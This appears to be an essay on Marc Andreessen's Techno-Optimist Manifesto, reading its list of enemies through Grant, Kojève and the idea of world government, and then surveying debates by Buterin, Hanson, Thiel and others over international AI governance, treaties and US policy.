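Grant starts from the liberal view that to be human is to be free to remake the world, which means that no idea of the human good may limit that freedom. Marxists still wanted technology to serve such a good, so Grant thought liberal capitalism was more radical than Marxism and expected it to win the Cold War. Technology then imposes uniformity, which Bunn (2025) illustrates in *Sacrificing Liberty* with the car. Drivers choose where to go, but they depend on a huge road system that makes places more alike, until even historic cities have the same coffee chains.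 People may have any private tastes they like, but the only accepted public purpose is the conquest of nature, and political questions become technical problems for experts.

Grant could cite much of the manifesto as evidence. Andreessen calls technology "the spearhead of progress", and Grant happens to use the word "spearhead" too. Andreessen writes that technology is "universalist" and indifferent to race, religion, national origin and sex, a list much like the distinctions Kojève expected to disappear. He says a "virtual United Nations of talent" builds it. He also quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and adds that the same holds for "the browser, the smartphone, the chatbot". Warhol meant it as praise of America, but "all the Cokes are the same" is close to Nietzsche's "everyone is the same".

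Andreessen can reply that his world has no final state. He calls markets "the ultimate infinite game", whereas in Kojève's account history ends. He also insists that people must work, and says that a universal basic income would turn them into "zoo animals". Kojève would not have been persuaded, because an endless desire for new goods is still an appetite, and on Love's reading he regarded consumer capitalism as a form of slavery to the animal desire for self-preservation. But Andreessen also praises bravery, adventure and greatness, so he wants people to do more than consume.

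Andreessen's best defence is political, since technology can spread through trade and imitation without a common government. The United States and the Soviet Union both built reactors, rockets and hydrogen bombs, and remained enemies. Andreessen expects rivalry to continue, because he wants "America and her allies" to be strong enough to beat autocratic states, and a universal state would have no allies or rivals. Gibbon's Europe is a good model for this defence, since its countries had similar religion, languages and manners, but an exile could still escape from one king to another.

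The defence is weaker against Kojève's own account of how the world would unite. He expected nations to form ever larger trading blocs and gradually agree on common law, without a conqueror. An essay on ISI's website describes globalisation as the current name for his idea. Dunn asks whether American companies with worldwide reach now play the role Grant expected of the American state, shaping speech and commerce with little public accountability. Andreessen would answer that competition restrains companies, since he believes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". That is hard to reconcile with his listing monopolies and cartels as enemies, and competition can also spread the same few products everywhere.

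Bunn thinks that Grant gave up on liberals too early. Adam Smith, one of Andreessen's patron saints, thought that people perfect their nature through sympathy and self-command, and a liberal who agrees can reject a technology that damages either. Fukuyama made a similar case against some biotechnology in 2002. Andreessen could use this reply, because he too writes of "flourishing through excellence". But he would then have to admit that some technologies should be stopped, and he treats most of the people who try to stop them as victims of bad ideas.

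Grant's own example supports the political defence. In the sixty years since he mourned Canada, it has shared most of its technology with the United States and still governs itself, though many of the same coffee chains operate on both sides of the border.

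## How supporters and critics read the list, and what it implies for global AI governance

Most early readers of the manifesto commented on its list of enemies, but few mentioned Kojève or More. In *My techno-optimism*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2023) listed the economists Noah Smith and Robin Hanson among the more positive early responses and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein among the more negative ones.

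### Supporters

Pethokoukis was the most enthusiastic, writing that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with, which presumably includes the enemies list. Hanson mostly agreed too, but on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called the manifesto uninspiring and found it hard to imagine it moving anybody to act. A commenter replied that Andreessen was only trying to show how he differs from the Democrats who make up most of the tech industry, and summed up his position in six items, the first of which was "Anti AI safety".

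Smith endorsed the manifesto but disagreed with part of its list of enemies. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he agrees that de-growth belongs on the list, but he would rather use statism, bureaucracy and monopolies than fight them. He argues that private firms do too little research because most of the benefit of an invention goes to people who did not pay for it. Governments can make up the difference, as the American government did with the Human Genome Project and the early internet. A monopoly with profits to spare can too, as AT&T did when its laboratory invented the transistor.

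Andreessen can't easily dismiss this objection, because he uses the same fact. He writes in the manifesto that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. Smith agrees, but points out that philanthropy never supplies enough of anything.

Smith also believes that societies will in the long run make choices that leave individuals freer, which he calls "a bit of a Fukuyaman idea". Fukuyama got the end of history from Kojève, so Smith, a prominent supporter of the manifesto, relies on an idea distantly derived from one Andreessen calls an enemy. Smith's version doesn't require a world state, so he can hold it and still support the manifesto.

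### Critics

Klein called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism". Pethokoukis complained to Andreessen that Klein had dismissed decades of policies that slowed innovation as an overcorrection. Andreessen was more generous and said that Klein was "almost there", because Klein had once criticised his own side for adding unrelated demands to a programme to build chip factories.

Other critics focused on the names Andreessen gives the "demoralization campaign". VentureBeat put ESG and "trust and safety" in its headline. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) added "risk management" and "social responsibility", and compared the manifesto to a catechism. A Fortune writer (2023) expected the "ivory tower" entry to amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley, presumably because technology founders can also be "unelected, and unaccountable".

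404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* reads the list as naming the enemies of AI in particular. The writer accuses Andreessen of fighting a straw man, since hardly anybody opposes technology as such. People disagree about who should decide how to use it, and the writer thinks Andreessen wants to leave that to markets, where venture capitalists like him have an advantage. The headline goes a little beyond the manifesto, whose "murder" line does not mention regulation, but the inference is reasonable because Andreessen clearly expects regulation to slow AI down.

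The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Conjuring the End*, reads the list as part of a quasi-religious story in which technology saves humanity by defeating whatever stands in its way. She finds a similar story among effective altruists, many of whom fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and notes that investors back both camps. Her reading explains why the enemies are so varied, because in a story of good and evil they only need to oppose technology to count as evil. But it does not help readers judge whether a particular enemy belongs on the list.

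Hanson, Schwarz and the 404 Media writer don't mention Sowell, Kojève or More. Commentators who discuss the sentence naming all three mostly focus on Sowell, usually to ask whether Andreessen is himself a utopian. Kojève has attracted very little comment, even though his is the only one of the three phrases that describes a world government.

### Does the list include global AI governance?

Andreessen came closest to explaining the Kojève reference in his interview with Pethokoukis, which probably took place within about three weeks of the manifesto's publication. The transcript has no date, but the two men discuss a column Klein published on 26 October 2023, and Andreessen speaks of the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November, as current news.

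Andreessen told Pethokoukis that people with the unconstrained vision expect a revolution to make everything fair and free. He said they think war will end "because you will have a global government". He later added that, in the real world, a single global government would not make every decision wisely and kindly.

Sowell's definition of the unconstrained vision does not include world government. Andreessen seems to have combined his three enemies into one idea, a perfect society that planners run for all of humanity. He was explaining why, in his view, the same people oppose nuclear power and AI, so he does associate the dream of a global government with resistance to AI. But he did not say that people who want rules for AI want a world government to make them.

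The manifesto contains some further support for reading the list as an attack on global AI governance. Andreessen's names for the demoralization campaign include the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and "existential risk", the most common reason for wanting international controls on AI. His claim that slowing AI causes deaths would also count against a treaty as much as against a national law.

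The timing also fits. The UN launched an advisory body on AI ten days after the manifesto appeared, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley the following week. But this is weak evidence, because Andreessen had already made much the same case in June, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". The Fortune article treated the manifesto as that essay's sequel.

Andreessen told Pethokoukis that the Bletchley summit was an open attempt at regulatory capture, and explained it with an old story about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was evil, while bootleggers wanted to ban it because they would become the only suppliers. In AI, he said, the Baptists are people who honestly fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are a few big companies that want rules so demanding that only two, three or four firms can comply.

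Andreessen opposed an actual attempt at international AI governance in an interview soon after publishing the manifesto. But his reason comes from a different entry in the list, the one about regulatory capture and cartels, and it would apply just as well to a California law. He distrusts regulators at every level, and his other examples of harmful regulation in the interview are all American: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Dodd-Frank banking law, and the officials who were keeping a SpaceX rocket on the ground to protect birds.

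The bootlegger argument is a useful warning about who gains from a rule, but it can't show that the Baptists are wrong about the danger. It also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in the start-ups that expensive rules would shut out.

There are two good reasons not to read global AI governance into the sentence that names Sowell, Kojève and More. Andreessen names no AI treaty or agency in the manifesto, and a treaty between states is not a world state, because countries that sign one keep their own laws, courts and armies and can usually withdraw. Kojève did expect international agreements to grow together until they covered the world, so someone who took him seriously might see any treaty as a step toward a world state. But by that reasoning the trade agreements he worked on would be enemies too, and Andreessen supports trade.

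Few commentators have connected the sentence about Sowell, Kojève and More with AI treaties. The writer at 404 Media comes closest, by calling the whole list enemies of AI, but does not discuss international bodies. Readers can safely conclude from the sentence only that Andreessen opposes a world government, whether it controls AI or anything else. He probably opposes more modest agreements too, judging by what he says about slowing AI.

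### Would controlling AI take a world government?

The difference between a treaty and a world state matters less if a treaty could control AI only by becoming a world state. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is a real danger. In *My techno-optimism*, he writes that the usual plans of people who worry about AI lead to "a minimal AI world government". One of these plans is a "multinational AGI consortium", in which countries would develop the most advanced AI together. If the consortium built an AI far more intelligent than people, Buterin expects that it would become a world government, even if its founders did not intend it to.

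Buterin fears such a government for much the same reason as Strauss, and explains how AI would make it worse. The rulers of large empires could never watch everybody, so their opponents could regroup far away. But in 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin thinks similar tools could let 500 people, or even five, control a country. In a 2024 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or weeks later.

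Buterin also told Wiblin that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 per cent. He doubts that competition, which Andreessen relies on, would keep power divided. If every AI doubles its abilities each year, a system that starts out twice as capable as its rival will stay twice as capable. But if more capable systems improve faster, the leader's advantage will keep growing until nobody can catch up. A free race could then end with one company or government in charge of the world, which is roughly what Andreessen says he is against.

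That outcome is far from certain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what might follow the first AI as capable as people, also lists the possibility that competitors soon catch up and little changes.

Buterin ran nine small social media polls asking whether people would rather let a single body have very advanced AI ten years before anyone else or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority preferred the delay in every poll, whether the single body was a company, a government or an international organisation. His followers are hardly typical of the public, but the results made him wonder whether agreements banning the most advanced AI research would be more popular than licences for a few firms. Such a ban would need many countries to cooperate, so a person can dread world government as much as Andreessen does and still consider international limits on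 AI.

Buterin's preferred approach is "d/acc", which he restated in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). It would speed up technology in general but favour the kinds that help people defend themselves over the kinds that help them do harm. Good defences also reduce the need for a powerful authority. If scientists can make vaccines quickly, for example, governments have less reason to police people who spread a disease. In March 2026 he opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI data centres. Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*, reports that he would prefer a way of cutting computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. Such a cut would achieve little unless the countries with the most chips took part.

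According to Wiblin, both Andreessen and an account devoted to warnings about AI shared *My techno-optimism* approvingly. Wiblin suspects that much of the quarrel over AI is about trust in authority. People who most fear uncontrolled AI would accept more central control as the lesser evil, while those who most fear central control reject any proposal that seems to require it. Wiblin attributed his own trust in governments to growing up in Australia, and Buterin answered that he was "from Mother Russia".

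Andreessen expects a global government to make bad decisions, but Hanson, in a post called "Beware Competent World Govt", worries about a competent one. The post concerns futarchy, his proposal that governments choose policies by looking at bets on their results. If this worked, organisations could grow much larger without becoming unmanageable, and countries might even form a world government. One commenter on Overcoming Bias took him to mean that such a government could plausibly lead to human extinction if it pursued the wrong goals. Another agreed that world government was a danger, arguing that only rivalry puts societies under pressure to adapt.

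In his lectures on the Antichrist, the investor Peter Thiel, co-founder of the data company Palantir, makes a connection that readers might expect from Andreessen. He warns that fear of technologies such as AI could lead people to accept a one-world state that promises to keep them safe. Thiel gave the lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 and tried to repeat them in Rome in March 2026. In *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026) regard the lectures as marketing for private intelligence companies and argue that the enemy Thiel really has in mind is China.

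Cesarale and Pasquinelli also quote "The Straussian Moment", an essay Thiel presented in 2004. In it he called a world state "a logical impossibility" unless aliens invade, so he has either changed his mind or now fears a state that only claims to unite everyone. He also preferred Echelon, a secret intelligence network, to the United Nations. That is strange for an opponent of global power, because Echelon also operates across borders and is even less accountable to voters.

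Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) groups Andreessen with Thiel and Elon Musk as men who think they alone are willing to tell the public hard truths. They may well share that attitude, but Thiel's argument is poor evidence of what Andreessen meant, because Andreessen does not mention the Antichrist in the manifesto or say that fear of AI will produce a world state.

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes world government for more practical reasons. People who suffered under its policies would have nowhere to move to, and voters, who often know little about national politics, would understand global politics even less. But Cato also argues that the world can solve its problems without a world government, and advocates of limited AI agreements would agree.

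Some people do want the world government that Andreessen lists as an enemy. CWPS (2025) argues that technological dangers keep multiplying and that existing institutions are neither strong enough nor global enough to control them. But the declaration countries signed at Bletchley was voluntary and gave nobody the power to enforce it.

Buterin offers a good example of a limited agreement that worked, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering, and the countries that signed it remained independent. Buterin credits the recovery to deliberate action by governments and the public, not to Andreessen's "techno-capital machine".

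AI would be harder to control than ozone-destroying chemicals, because industry found affordable substitutes for those and no country's military strength depended on them. A country that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain both wealth and military power, so an agreement would need inspectors. Their powers could be fairly narrow as long as the most advanced AI requires enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. Buterin points out that stopping small groups with ordinary computers would take a world government strong enough to find them all. The amount of government power needed to control AI therefore depends partly on how much AI costs to build.

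### American policy and "Pacing the Frontier"

The American government has since taken a position close to Andreessen's. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the message at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. But the administration is open to some international cooperation. The day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help enforce the international ban on biological weapons.

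There is no evidence that the manifesto caused any of this. American politicians distrusted international bodies long before AI, and the Senate kept the country out of the League of Nations after the First World War. Kratsios was once Thiel's chief of staff, so he could have picked up a dislike of global governance elsewhere. If Andreessen has influenced the policy, he more likely did so by advising Trump in person than through the manifesto's sentence about Kojève.

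Many people who build AI want more international coordination. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. Andreessen condemns "deceleration" in his list, so he would presumably count this effort as an enemy, and he could add that the signatories' employers might profit from rules that keep out competitors. But the signatories asked a national government to work with others, which would not require any country to give up its own laws or army.
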